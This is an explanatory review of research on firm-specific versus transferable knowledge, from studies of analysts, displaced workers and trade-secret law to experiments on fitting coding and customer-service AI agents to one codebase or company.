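Wall Street analysts who changed banks performed about 20% worse on average and had not recovered five years later, although they seem less dependent on their workplace than surgeons. Most of them stayed in New York and went on covering the same industry for the same investors. For *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) tracked 1,052 analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996, all of whom had appeared in a magazine's annual ranking by professional investors. They also interviewed people on Wall Street, 85% of whom thought an analyst's performance did not depend on the firm.

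How much the analysts' performance fell depended on where they went and whether colleagues went with them. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found the largest declines among analysts who moved to a bank with weaker capabilities and among those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable banks did worse for only two years. Those who moved to a stronger bank, or took colleagues with them, had no significant decline.

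These differences help to separate lost knowledge from lost resources. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch told Groysberg and colleagues about spending three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill would have obtained in under an hour. Losing such support in a move to a weaker bank can cause a lasting decline in performance, even if the analyst knows exactly what to do. Resources should matter less in moves between banks of similar strength, so the two-year dip after those moves is a better indication of how long it takes to learn a new firm. Analysts who moved to stronger banks presumably had just as much to learn, but better support may have hidden the effect on their performance. Those who brought a team kept colleagues who already knew how to work together, which suggests that some local knowledge belonged to the team rather than the bank.

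Moving may not have caused all of the average fall. Banks tend to hire stars at their peak, and people at their peak usually do somewhat worse afterwards. But this can't easily explain why analysts who moved to a similar bank had caught up by the third year with those who stayed. A bigger problem is that analysts with offers from stronger banks, or with colleagues willing to follow them, may have been better than the rest in ways the ranking missed. Women who were star analysts were an exception to the fall. In an IESE Insight column, *Transferable skills?*, Groysberg writes that they often kept doing well after a move, which he attributes partly to their having relied less on networks inside the old firm. If he is right, two people in the same job can differ in how much of their success is local to their firm.

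### Pay after a move

Studies of pay cover far more kinds of work. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, followed more than 100,000 workers through German social security records from 1975 to 2001. They combined these records with surveys in which 30,000 employees described the tasks in their jobs, and calculated how much the tasks of any two occupations differed. A baker's tasks were similar to a cook's, while the move between the least similar occupations in the data was from banker to unskilled construction worker.

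The idea of *task-specific human capital* is close to Lazear's mixtures. If all tasks are either analytical or manual, a worker who changes occupation keeps a share of this skill equal to one minus the difference between the two occupations' weights on analytical tasks. Someone who moves from an occupation with a weight of 0.75 to one with 0.5 keeps 75%. A carpenter can therefore take more of this skill to cabinet-making than to baking, even though both moves count as a change of occupation.

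What university graduates learned in their first ten years of work raised their wages by about 36%. Gathmann and Schönberg attributed 46% of this growth to general experience, 40% to task-specific skill and only 14% to skill useful in a single occupation. Graduates who lost their jobs after ten years would lose about 12% of their pay if they moved to a similar occupation, but 30% if they moved to a distant one. Poletaev and Robinson's *Human capital specificity* also found that laid-off workers' wage losses in the United States were more closely related to changes in the mix of skills they used than to changes of industry or occupation.

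These results suggest that most of what people learn at work is portable, but they don't show how much of it is specific to one firm. The German calculation has no separate category for firm-specific skill. About nine in ten of the workers who changed occupation also changed firm, so some of the firm-specific skill they lost may be counted as lost occupational skill.

In *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) looked more directly at what people lose when they lose an employer. They compared 3,032 workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in mass layoffs around the Great Recession with 13,290 similar workers who kept theirs. Everyone in both groups had been with their employer for at least six years. Five years later, the laid-off workers earned 16% less. The state records hours as well as earnings, so the researchers could calculate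 hourly pay. Shorter hours explained 45% of the gap and lower hourly pay the other 55%.

Lower hourly pay could have several causes. A worker may leave a firm that pays everyone well for a less generous one. Some workers lose firm-specific skill. Others lose a good *match*, meaning that they suited that employer particularly well. A bookkeeper who happens to get on with a difficult owner is a good match from the first day, while one who spends a year learning how the owner likes the accounts has acquired skill. The draft of June 2018 could not separate lost skill from lost matches. In a revision a year later, Lachowska and colleagues attributed more than half of the fall in hourly pay to lost matches. They also found that 70% of the laid-off workers had moved to employers at least as generous as the old one. Lost skill can therefore explain less than half of the fall, and much of what earlier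 studies of pay treated as local knowledge may have been something else, such as good matches.

### Why pay and performance give different answers

| Who moved | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons working at several hospitals | Team and equipment | Recent practice elsewhere had no measurable benefit |
| Star analysts, to a similar bank | Colleagues and systems | Performance dipped for two years |
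| German graduates, to a similar occupation | A few tasks, and usually the firm | Pay fell by 12% |
| German graduates, to a distant occupation | Most tasks, and usually the firm | Pay fell by 30% |
| Washington workers after mass layoffs | The firm, and sometimes the work | Earnings were 16% lower after five years |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The surgeons and analysts kept doing the same tasks, so any loss in performance had to come from the change of workplace. The German workers changed tasks, and the size of their loss depended mainly on how different the new tasks were. A surgeon could therefore lose something by changing hospitals and far more by moving to an unrelated occupation.

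Pay can also understate the value of local knowledge. If a worker's knowledge of the firm is worth £10,000 a year and she receives half of that in wages, leaving costs her £5,000 a year, although the firm loses £10,000 of output. Pay can overstate the value too, because some firms pay senior staff more than they produce, either to reward long service or because those staff bargain well. Measuring performance instead of pay avoids the effect of bargaining, but a worker's performance also depends on the nurses, salespeople or assistants she works with, who may be better at one employer than another.

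The evidence from operating theatres still conflicts with Lazear's view that firm-specific knowledge is minor. Surgery may be unusual because the team works together in real time and small delays can kill. Lazear's view might be more accurate for work that an agent does alone from documents. Performance is a better guide than wages to how a copy of a model would do at a new site, since nobody has to bargain over a copy's wages.

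### What faster learning inside firms would be worth

Knowledge that never leaves a firm can still be very valuable to it. Beraja and Talamàs (2026), in *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, estimate how much more the US economy would produce if AI let firms learn sooner what they now learn over decades. In their thought experiment, young firms are immediately as productive as mature ones, and would-be founders can tell which projects would survive to maturity. Output then grows by a factor of

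(y × ℓ)^(1−ν)

Here y is the size of mature firms relative to the average firm, ℓ is their lifespan relative to the average, and ν measures how slowly returns diminish as a firm grows. US workplaces more than 46 years old are about three times the average size and are expected to last 68 years, compared with an average of 10. With the standard value of 0.75 for ν, the formula gives 21^0.25, so output would roughly double. Output would rise by 60% if AI let firms skip only the first 20 years of learning, and by 22% if it let them skip only the first five.

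Only about a quarter of the gain comes from higher productivity. The rest comes from having more firms, because fewer would fail early. Beraja and Talamàs also found that an industry's potential gain had little to do with how easily it could adopt language models.

A doubling is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. It compares two fully adjusted economies and assumes that faster learning could supply everything that makes old firms bigger. Some old firms are probably bigger because they have a good location or loyal customers, which an agent can't acquire in a week by reading files.

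The estimate also doesn't separate local from transferable knowledge. Beraja and Talamàs describe what firms accumulate as internal and impossible to trade, which suggests a good part of it is local. If so, agents could be worth a great deal to the economy, but pooling their lessons would add little.

### What the law lets an employee take

Courts have long made a similar distinction, because firms sue former employees for using what they learned. In the United States and England, people may take their general skill, knowledge and experience to a new employer, even a direct competitor, but they may not take the old employer's trade secrets. In US law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

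The leading English case is *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1986. Faccenda sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. Its sales manager left to start a rival van business, and several colleagues joined him. They knew the customers' addresses, usual orders and prices, and the best routes. The judges held that none of this was a trade secret, and Faccenda lost. They considered the nature of the job and of the information, whether the employer had made clear that the information was confidential, and whether it could easily be separated from other things the employee was free to use.

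The law can protect confidential information even when a former employee has it only in memory. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), insurance agents in Washington State had gone to a competitor and approached their old clients, in one case from memory. The state's supreme court held that it made no difference whether an employee had written down a confidential client list or memorised it. English courts can also stop someone from using a memorised trade secret. But under *Faccenda*, employees must keep a lesser kind of confidential information to themselves only while they work for the firm, and may use it after they leave if they simply remember it. They may not copy out a customer list, or deliberately learn it by heart, to take with them.

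Judges in these cases decide what a former employee may take, which is a separate question from what would be useful elsewhere. Faccenda's former employees were free to use its delivery routes, though these were worthless to a chicken seller in another county. A secret process that raised output in any chemical plant would be highly transferable, but taking it would probably be unlawful. A developer that sorted its agents' lessons only by how useful they would be elsewhere would therefore tend to pool some of its customers' most valuable secrets. It also needs to check whether it has permission to share them.

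It is unclear how far the general-skill rule would protect an agent. Courts let people keep their skills partly because people have to earn a living, and a copy of a model doesn't. An agent's memory store looks more like a copied list than something an employee happens to remember, since it is written, searchable and easy to separate into individual facts. A lesson in a model's weights is much harder to isolate. In *Faccenda*, that kind of difficulty counted in the employee's favour, but a court might be less sympathetic to a company that had chosen to train its model that way.

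### From employees to copies of a model

Several problems that complicate the human studies don't arise when the worker is a copy of a model. Two instances of the same model start with identical skill, so neither can be on the way up or past its peak, and neither has a wage that depends on bargaining or long service. A researcher can also run the same model at a new site with and without its lessons from the old site and attribute the difference to the lessons, which is impossible with a surgeon. But the sites still differ, and the firms that adopt agents first may not be typical.

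The question of who pays for training also applies to AI agents. A customer may spend weeks correcting an agent, and if the lessons are general, pooling them across customers would let the customer's competitors use them. By Becker's reasoning, the customer would then put less effort into teaching unless its contract kept the lessons private or it got something in return. Local lessons don't have this problem, because competitors could do little with them.

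An agent that changes employers still leaves behind its relationships and local tools. An agent that replaces another instance at a hospital can inherit all its notes on how the surgeons like to work. If it goes to a new hospital instead, nobody there knows which of its warnings to take seriously or how to phrase a request so that it does what they want, because copying the agent doesn't copy what its colleagues have learned about it. An agent that can find any figure in seconds in one bank's database may also move to a bank that has no such database, as the analyst who left Merrill Lynch did.

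## Coding agents fitted to one codebase

Several research groups have measured how much knowing a codebase helps a coding agent work in it. A project's code is kept in a *repository*, along with a record of past changes to it. Several of the experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent reads a report and edits the code, and it succeeds if the project's automated tests then pass. Django, a toolkit for building websites, accounts for 231 of the problems, SymPy, which does algebra, for 75, and Sphinx, which produces documentation, for 44.

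### Training on one repository

In January 2026 the Allen Institute for AI released SERA, a cheap way to fit an open model to any codebase. In *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a larger teacher model produces worked examples for a smaller student model to imitate. Developers usually make such examples by planting a bug that breaks the project's tests and keeping only the repairs that make the tests pass again, a method that works only if the project has good tests.

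SERA relies on two attempts by the teacher instead. In the first, the teacher gets a vague instruction, for example that something is wrong with the code's clarity near a randomly chosen function, and makes whatever change seems to fit. It then writes a description of that change, like the ones programmers attach to their work. In the second attempt, the teacher sees only the description and tries to make the same change again. A program then compares the edited lines:

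overlap = lines of the first change that reappear in the second / all lines of the first change

If the first attempt changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, the overlap is 0.6. When fitting a model to one repository, Shen and colleagues kept second attempts with an overlap of at least 0.5, and added some first attempts. In a separate experiment on general data, student models learned just as well from attempts that had not been checked for overlap. Shen and colleagues suggest that a student mostly learns how to find its way around code and turn an instruction into an edit, and that even a wrong answer can show how to do both.

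For each of the three repositories, they trained a student on 8,000 examples at a cost of about $1,300. None of the examples used the test problems. For comparison, they trained another student on 10,000 examples from a general collection of 121 codebases.

| Problems from | Student trained on that repository | Student trained on general data | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2% solved | 45.6% | 51.2% |
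| SymPy | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| Sphinx | 37.1% | – | 43.5% |

On Django, success rose as the training mixture shifted from general data to Django examples. A student trained only on Django examples matched the teacher at about 8,000 examples, while one trained only on general data still fell short at 16,000.

Django examples therefore helped more than general ones, by 6.6 points in the table. The student with general training failed on 54.4% of Django problems, and Django training removed about an eighth of those failures. Missing local knowledge caused roughly that share at minimum, because the examples probably didn't cover everything worth knowing about Django. But the student gained far more from general training, which raised its score on the whole benchmark from 24.4% to 46.6% with 16,000 examples.

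The results for the other two repositories are weaker. The Sphinx student fell six points short of its teacher, and its scores varied widely from run to run. For each repository, Shen and colleagues tried three ways of filtering the examples, and the table shows the best score. With no filter, the SymPy student solved 46.7%, less than the student with general training. They also fitted one student to two repositories, with 4,000 examples from each. It solved 50.1% of the Django problems but only 46.2% of the SymPy ones, again less than the student with general training. The Django examples may have interfered, or 4,000 SymPy examples may have been too few.

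Shen and colleagues have low confidence in the result that a student can match its teacher, because the difference in scores is within the noise. The result also depends on how much text the models can read. The scores in the table come from tests that limited every model to about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. With double that limit, all three students fell behind the teacher, by 2 points on Django, 8 on SymPy and 13 on Sphinx. Shen and colleagues attribute this to having trained the students only at the shorter length. Knowing the repository in advance may also help less when a model can read more of it during the test. Either way, this result counts against their claim that fitted open models have an advantage that the leading laboratories can't overcome at any scale.

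### Written guides to a repository

Developers can also give an agent local knowledge by writing it down, which takes fewer resources. More than 60,000 open-source repositories contain a context file, often named AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads before it starts work. The file usually describes how the code is laid out, which tools to use and how to run the tests.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ETH Zurich, found that these files made little difference to success rates. The researchers tested four pairings of agent and model on 300 problems from popular repositories and 138 new problems from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written context files. Files written by the models lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the popular repositories and 2 points on the others; neither change was statistically significant.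 The developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points, which could also be chance (p = 0.21). The model-written files raised the cost of a task by 20% on the popular repositories and 23% on the others, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. They used a particular package manager 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the extra cost. Most of the files included an overview of the repository, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

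*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) reported a similar result for two newer agents, after 288 runs on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code passed 53% of the time without a guide and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. But Khatri calculated that a study this small would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

Khatri also inspected the near misses, which are more informative than the averages. In one, the agent had to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but its code waited for a rejection and then tried again. In another, the agent knew the right rule from reading the code but applied it wrongly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill rather than any fact a guide could have supplied. Skill isn't always so easy to separate from knowledge of the project, since a project may have its own preference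 about when to renew tokens. But when Khatri reran two of these tasks, the real guides never turned a failure into a pass.

Testing and revising a guide seems to make it more helpful. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) started with a short guide that combined a map of the code with generic advice. In each round, a model invented ten bugs, tried to fix each one using the guide, judged its own attempts and proposed edits to the guide. After three to five rounds, they gave the refined guide to an agent running on the same model. Over four trials of SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 25.5% of problems with no guide, 28.3% with the original guide and 33.0% with the refined one.

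The agent produced a change that the benchmark could test for 56% of problems with the refined guide and 42% with no guide. This accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since roughly three in five of those changes were correct in either case. Shepard and Albrecht think the guide mainly led the agent to the right file. A bug report often names a feature that users see, while the fault is in an internal module with a different name. The refined guide seemed to help less in Django, where files tend to be where a programmer would expect them, though the numbers for individual repositories are small.

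Only 30% of the lines the refinement added referred to particular files, functions or modules. Another 47% were general procedure, such as noting which test fails before trying to fix it, and 23% were rules about the quality of the output, such as showing real test results instead of making them up. These last two groups might be useful to an agent in any repository. Shepard and Albrecht didn't test the general and specific lines separately, so it isn't clear which produced the gain. Researchers have also tested carrying notes from one kind of programming task to another.

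They did test the guides on another model of similar size, and its success rate fell to 13.2%, from 28.4% with no guide. It responded to the detailed instructions by writing about what it would do instead of doing it. Unlike the memory stores described earlier, these guides did not remain useful when a different model took over. A lesson may therefore be specific to one model as well as to one site.

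### What an agent can look up

These findings conflict less if local facts are separated by how long they take to rediscover. An agent that doesn't know where Django's database code is can find it quickly by searching. That fact is local, since it is no use in SymPy, but a note of it saves a minute at most, and the agent has to read the note during every task, including tasks unrelated to databases. A convention that appears nowhere in the code is different, because the agent can't find it by searching.

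Suppose two facts each matter in one task out of twenty. The agent could find the first in a minute, so having it in advance saves an average of three seconds per task. The agent can't find the second, and each resulting mistake takes up an hour of a developer's time, so having it saves an average of three minutes per task. The second fact saves 60 times as much time as the first, although both are equally local.

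Gloaguen and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting all the other documentation from the less familiar repositories. Model-written files, which had not helped before, then raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average, so the information was useful when agents couldn't read it in another document. This may also partly explain why a guide helped Shepard and Albrecht's agent, which had room for only about 16,000 tokens and so couldn't read much of the code at once.

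Some facts fall in between, because an agent can discover them only by wasting time. One of Khatri's repositories had a guide warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Without the guide, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per task. That fell to 2.4 times when the guide was in its instructions, and to 1.7 times when it had a copy to consult as needed. Both versions cut the time taken by about a quarter, though the agent didn't pass more tasks. These results come from a handful of tasks in one repository, and Codex showed no such saving in time.

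Meta (2026) gives examples of facts that are harder to find, from one of its private data pipelines. Two configuration modes use different names for the same operation, and swapping the names produces wrong output without an error message. The code also labels dozens of values as deprecated, which an agent asked to tidy up would reasonably delete, but deleting them would break compatibility with existing data. Meta had more than 50 specialised agents read over 4,100 files and write 59 short guides, which recorded over 50 such patterns. In a preliminary test on six tasks, agents with the guides used about 40% fewer tool calls.

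That test measured effort on very few tasks, so it doesn't show that the agents made fewer mistakes. Meta says nobody had written the patterns down, yet its agents found them by reading the code and its comments. Any agent could in principle have done the same, but it would hardly read 4,100 files to make one small change. A company like Meta can therefore gain from working out such facts once and sharing them among all its agent instances, even though they are no use to anyone else. It also has to keep the notes current, and Meta uses automated jobs to check and repair its guides every few weeks.

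Meta argues in reply to the ETH Zurich study that models already know projects such as Django from their original training, so a guide is redundant. This is reasonable for the popular repositories, but Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear benefit in the less familiar ones either. They also found no consistent difference between problems from before and after a model's training cutoff. However, the less familiar repositories were still public Python projects with documentation, while Meta's pipeline was private and had hardly any.

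### Habits in a project's history

An agent can also learn from how a project's code has changed. Past changes show what the developers chose when faced with a particular problem, while the current code doesn't show which alternatives they rejected. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt old tasks from a private repository without seeing the answers. It then compared each attempt with the change that the project's experts had accepted, and wrote down what it should have done differently. After 24 such lessons, this agent and one without the notes both attempted seven later tasks.

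Li and colleagues tried four ways of organising the lessons. In the best case, the notes raised the overlap between the files the agent changed and those the experts changed from 61% to 80%. The agent's changes were also less bloated, at 69% longer than the experts' with notes, compared with 159% longer without. In one task, the notes led the agent to the right file to fix a bug, while the agent without them edited an unrelated module.

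The notes didn't improve the style of the code. In the one set-up for which Li and colleagues give details, two AI judges preferred the style of the agent with notes in 27% of comparisons and that of the agent without them in 38%, and called the rest ties. This result may still fit the idea that a project's conventions are the valuable part of the notes, although nobody predicted it beforehand. An agent can copy naming and layout from the code next to its edit, so it may not need notes to match the style. It is much harder to work out from that code which part of the project should handle a task, or that a function elsewhere already does part of it.

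Seven tasks are too few for firm conclusions. The agent without notes did the same tasks in all four set-ups, yet its file overlap ranged from 61% to 72%, so part of the 19-point gain is probably noise. Averaged over the set-ups, the overlap was 68% without notes and 78% with them. Li and colleagues don't report whether the finished code worked.

### Two private codebases at IBM

In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues at IBM (2026) tested which parts of a company's code a model has to learn. They used two private repositories, a database system with 13 million lines of C and C++ and a property-management platform with 1.3 million lines of Java. The company's developers wanted a tool that would finish a piece of code at the press of a key, without written instructions.

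In one test, models had to fill in a call that records an error in the database system's log. The project's format requires several values in a fixed order, followed by optional details between special start and end markers. A general 120-billion-parameter model got three of the required values and left out the markers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the repository supplied usable values for everything required and three of the four optional details. Its severity level differed from the developer's, but choosing that level depends on judgement as much as on convention.

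The researchers measured how many single-character edits would turn the best opening portion of a model's suggestion into the code the developer wanted. These are the results for one of the two small models they trained, Granite:

| Code to complete | Database: before training | Database: after | Java platform: before | Java platform: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging call | 347 | 129 | 40 | 29 |
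| Other function call | 84 | 42 | 40 | 21 |
| Body of a function | 404 | 321 | 343 | 224 |
| Body of a loop | 284 | 238 | 142 | 153 |
| Body of an "if" branch | 188 | 229 | 132 | 144 |
| Body of an "else" branch | 186 | 189 | 60 | 78 |

The model improved most, proportionally, on logging and other function calls, where the house rules leave little choice. It barely improved or got worse on branches, whose contents depend more on what the program has to do. The pattern is less clear for the other model, Llama, which also improved greatly on loops in the Java code, though it started from a far worse score. Each figure is based on 13 to 80 test cases.

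This supports the view that conventions are the local knowledge most worth having, but some of them can be looked up. Finkler and colleagues gave the untrained Granite model a few similar snippets from the repository. For logging calls in the database system, this cut the edits from 347 to 170, about four-fifths of the improvement from training. For other function calls, it made almost no difference. The search only matched the code before the cursor, and an agent that could run its own searches might come closer to the results of training.

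Training also taught the models when to stop. Before training, they generated thousands of unwanted characters, and users valued the shorter suggestions. A model needs to stop at the right point in any repository, so some of what the models learned from private code was transferable. Other lessons seem to have applied to only part of the repository. When the training data included other parts of a file used for testing, the scores overstated how well the models worked for developers writing new code, because code within one file is more alike than code in different files.

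### Code that passes the tests but doesn't fit

The evidence from SWE-bench probably understates the value of local knowledge. The models were very likely trained on Django and the other popular projects, so even an agent without a guide started with some local knowledge. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they had no private repository with problems for testing their student models.

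A change can also pass the tests without fitting the project. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI models, maintainers reviewed code that agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR notes that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

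Some of the rejected code may have been poor by any project's standards, so this half does not measure missing local knowledge. But a guide could make an agent's code more acceptable to maintainers without changing its score, and the experiments with context files would have missed that. Li and colleagues and the IBM team came closer to measuring acceptability by comparing an agent's code with the developers' own. However, their measures penalise any solution that differs from the developers', even one the team would have accepted.

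## Customer-service agents that learn one company's rules

Someone who answers customers for a bank has to follow the bank's own rules, such as which lost cards to freeze and which to cancel. These rules are as local as a codebase's conventions, but banks usually write them down, so an agent can look them up during each conversation. Several studies have tested how much an agent gains from also keeping notes on its past cases.

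### A simulated bank

In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) invented a bank whose products, rules and procedures fill 698 documents. They wrote 97 tasks in which an agent talks to a customer, played by another model, and changes records in the bank's database. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. The average task requires 9.5 uses of the bank's software tools and information from 18.6 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's rules and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead.

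In July 2026, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem used this bank in *Learning on the Job* to test whether agents could learn from feedback. Each agent worked through the full set of 97 tasks four times. All the agents could search the bank's documents, and some could also search a memory store, which started empty. After each conversation, some of the agents with memory received only a pass or fail result. Others also received the correct sequence of actions when they failed. A real company might get the first kind of feedback when a customer confirms that a problem is solved, and the second when an expert reviews a case.

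The agent then wrote a rule in the form "WHEN the customer is in this situation, THEN take these actions". If it had received the correct actions, it had to copy them word for word, including product names and amounts. A program rejected any rule that left out an important detail. Placeholders replaced the customer's name and personal details. An agent that knew only that it had failed could record what to avoid, but was told not to guess the right answer.

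| Model and feedback | Average success | Solved in round 1 | Solved in round 4 | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 6 of 97 | 7 | 13 |
| Mistral Large, pass or fail | 10.3% | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Mistral Large, correct actions | 17.0% | 9 | 23 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 22 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correct actions | 39.7% | 26 | 48 | 62 |

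Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, succeeded 1.6 times as often with pass-or-fail feedback as with no memory, and 2.6 times as often with the correct actions. With the correct actions, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory.

Some of those 22 were probably luck. Without memory, Mistral solved eight of its 13 tasks only once in four attempts, and the total was still growing by about two tasks a round. In four more rounds without memory, it would probably have solved about five more, as many new tasks as it solved with pass-or-fail feedback. That feedback seems mainly to have helped Mistral repeat its successes. After passing a task, it passed again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 61% without memory, though both figures are based on few successes.

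### Answers or skill?

Every round used the same 97 tasks. The simulated customers varied their wording, but the correct actions stayed the same, and the notes contained them. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem reply that an agent still had to recognise which rule fitted a live conversation, and that real customers keep bringing the same problems. But they held back no tasks to test whether the notes helped with new cases. As evidence that the approach works more broadly, they cite their earlier work on programming, *Smarter Together* (Tablan, Taylor and colleagues, 2025).

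The results include an indirect test of whether lessons carry over between cases. By the time an agent reached the later tasks in the first round, it had already stored lessons from most of the others. If those lessons had helped with different cases, the agents with memory should have solved more tasks in that round than the agents without it. They solved about as many, and the small differences could easily be chance. A rule learned from one case therefore did little for other cases at the same bank.

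Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem suggest that this reflects the benchmark, where each task tends to depend on its own rule. Shi and colleagues defined the bank's products separately and linked them only where a task required it, so that rules wouldn't clash by accident. A real bank's rules probably have more in common, and learning one might make the next easier to apply. In the benchmark's bank, however, most lessons seem to have applied to a single situation rather than to the whole workplace.

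Having the correct actions in the store was often not enough either. After three rounds of corrections, Mistral still failed 74 of the 97 tasks and Sonnet failed 49. Shi and colleagues had earlier found that even when they gave agents exactly the documents each task needed, the best agent succeeded 39.7% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the best agent that had to search. The agents often failed because they couldn't work through long procedures and rules that affected one another.

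A more capable model should therefore do better at this bank without learning anything there, and newer models have done better. The best score rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% a few months later, according to *τ-knowledge*, a report from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark. By December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed a best score of 51.3%. That is slightly higher than Sonnet's score in its fourth round with corrections, although the test conditions differ.

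Part of the improvement came from better searching. Sierra found that GPT-5.5 searched the documents 9.1 times per task, compared with 19.4 for the older GPT-5.2, and succeeded more often. The strongest models also searched again when the conversation changed, such as when a customer mentioned a medical emergency. Searching well is a transferable skill for finding local knowledge, and it may be more useful than stored notes when the company has already written down its rules.

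### Reading another model's notes

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem also gave each model the notes that the other had built from corrections. Each model could search these notes but not change them. Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and Sonnet's by 6.6.

| Model doing the tasks | No notes | Mistral's notes | Sonnet's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 23.7% (own, round 4) | 28.9% |
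| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% | 49.5% (own, round 4) |

Much of the knowledge in the notes was therefore about the bank, and either model could use it. The experiment's design made this result likely, because both models had copied their rules from the same official answers. A harder test would be to swap notes that each model had worked out from pass-or-fail feedback alone.

The quality of the notes still seems to depend on which model wrote them. Both models did better with Sonnet's notes, even though Mistral failed more often and so received corrections for more tasks. Sonnet may have described the situations more clearly, which would help a reader recognise when a rule applied. Sonnet may also have benefited from reading notes in its own style. Other researchers have swapped notes between models in programming, and in the coding study described earlier, a refined guide made a second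 model perform much worse. A short rule that lists exact actions probably leaves less room for the writer's habits than a long guide does.

The three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the study. They ran each condition only once, and the agents always received correct, immediate feedback. A real company's feedback is often late, missing or wrong, and a mistaken correction could become a rule that every instance follows. The researchers have released their data and test software so others can repeat the work.

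### New tasks at the same company

*MemComposer* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) included the test that the bank study lacked. Small models practised on one set of tasks at a simulated retailer, airline and telecoms firm, and reviewed their own attempts. They then did different tasks at the same company with some of those reviewed attempts in context. When a simple search chose the most similar past attempts, average success rose from 33.5% to 44.4% for one model and from 42.5% to 56.9% for another. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers reported results for whichever number of past attempts worked best on the test tasks.

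Past cases seem to have been more useful here than at the bank because these companies give the agent most of their rules and tools at the start, so it has less to discover and more to practise. Exchanging a pair of shoes also involves much the same steps as exchanging a lamp. Xie and colleagues describe a past attempt that got a price difference wrong but showed how to carry out an exchange. With that attempt in context, the agent went from failing a new task four times out of four to passing it every time. Larger models may already be able to handle such steps, so they might gain less.

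Xie and colleagues also trained a separate model to choose which past attempts the agent should read, and in what order. It raised average success further, to 50.8% and 63.5%. Although they trained it only on the retailer's tasks, it also worked at the airline and the telecoms firm, where it chose from each company's own past attempts.

Cheng Yang and colleagues tested notes on new tasks a year earlier, in October 2025, in a paper also called *Learning on the Job*. Their agent, MUSE, ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and worked in a simulated software company, where it used chat, file-storage and project-planning programs and asked simulated colleagues for information. It took notes as it went through 18 practice tasks three times. The researchers then froze the notes and gave the agent 12 new tasks on which most models had scored close to zero.

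Half of each task's score came from the share of intermediate steps completed, and half from finishing the whole task. On the new tasks, the agent averaged 33.41% with notes and 23.65% without them, and completed 24 of 59 steps instead of 18. Finishing one more task adds at least four points to an average over 12 tasks, so the gain might come from just one or two tasks, though Yang and colleagues call it strong evidence that the notes generalise.

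Another of their experiments suggests a smaller effect. They ran the agent on all 175 tasks, again with notes from the 18 practice tasks, and published the score for each task. On the same 12 new tasks, the agent completed only 20 steps and averaged 26.0%, barely better than without notes. The true gain could therefore be anywhere from very little to about ten points.

The notes are mostly about tools and general work habits rather than the company. Some of the examples that Yang and colleagues print explain how to log in to the chat program and why it's better to open a shared folder by its address than by clicking links. Others recommend writing files with Python and marking missing information as "Not Available" instead of inventing it. The advice on the chat program would help at any company that uses it, and the advice on missing information would help almost anywhere. If the gain is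 real, much of it may therefore transfer to other companies, though the researchers didn't test the notes at a second one.

### A real support centre

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied how people pooled knowledge through an AI model. The 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large American firm that sells business software. A supplier trained a version of GPT-3 on the firm's past conversations, giving extra weight to those of its best performers. The tool suggested replies and linked to the firm's internal documentation, and workers could ignore it.

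The firm introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two people to run the training. Workers in the same office got access at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each worker's output with the output of colleagues who were still waiting.

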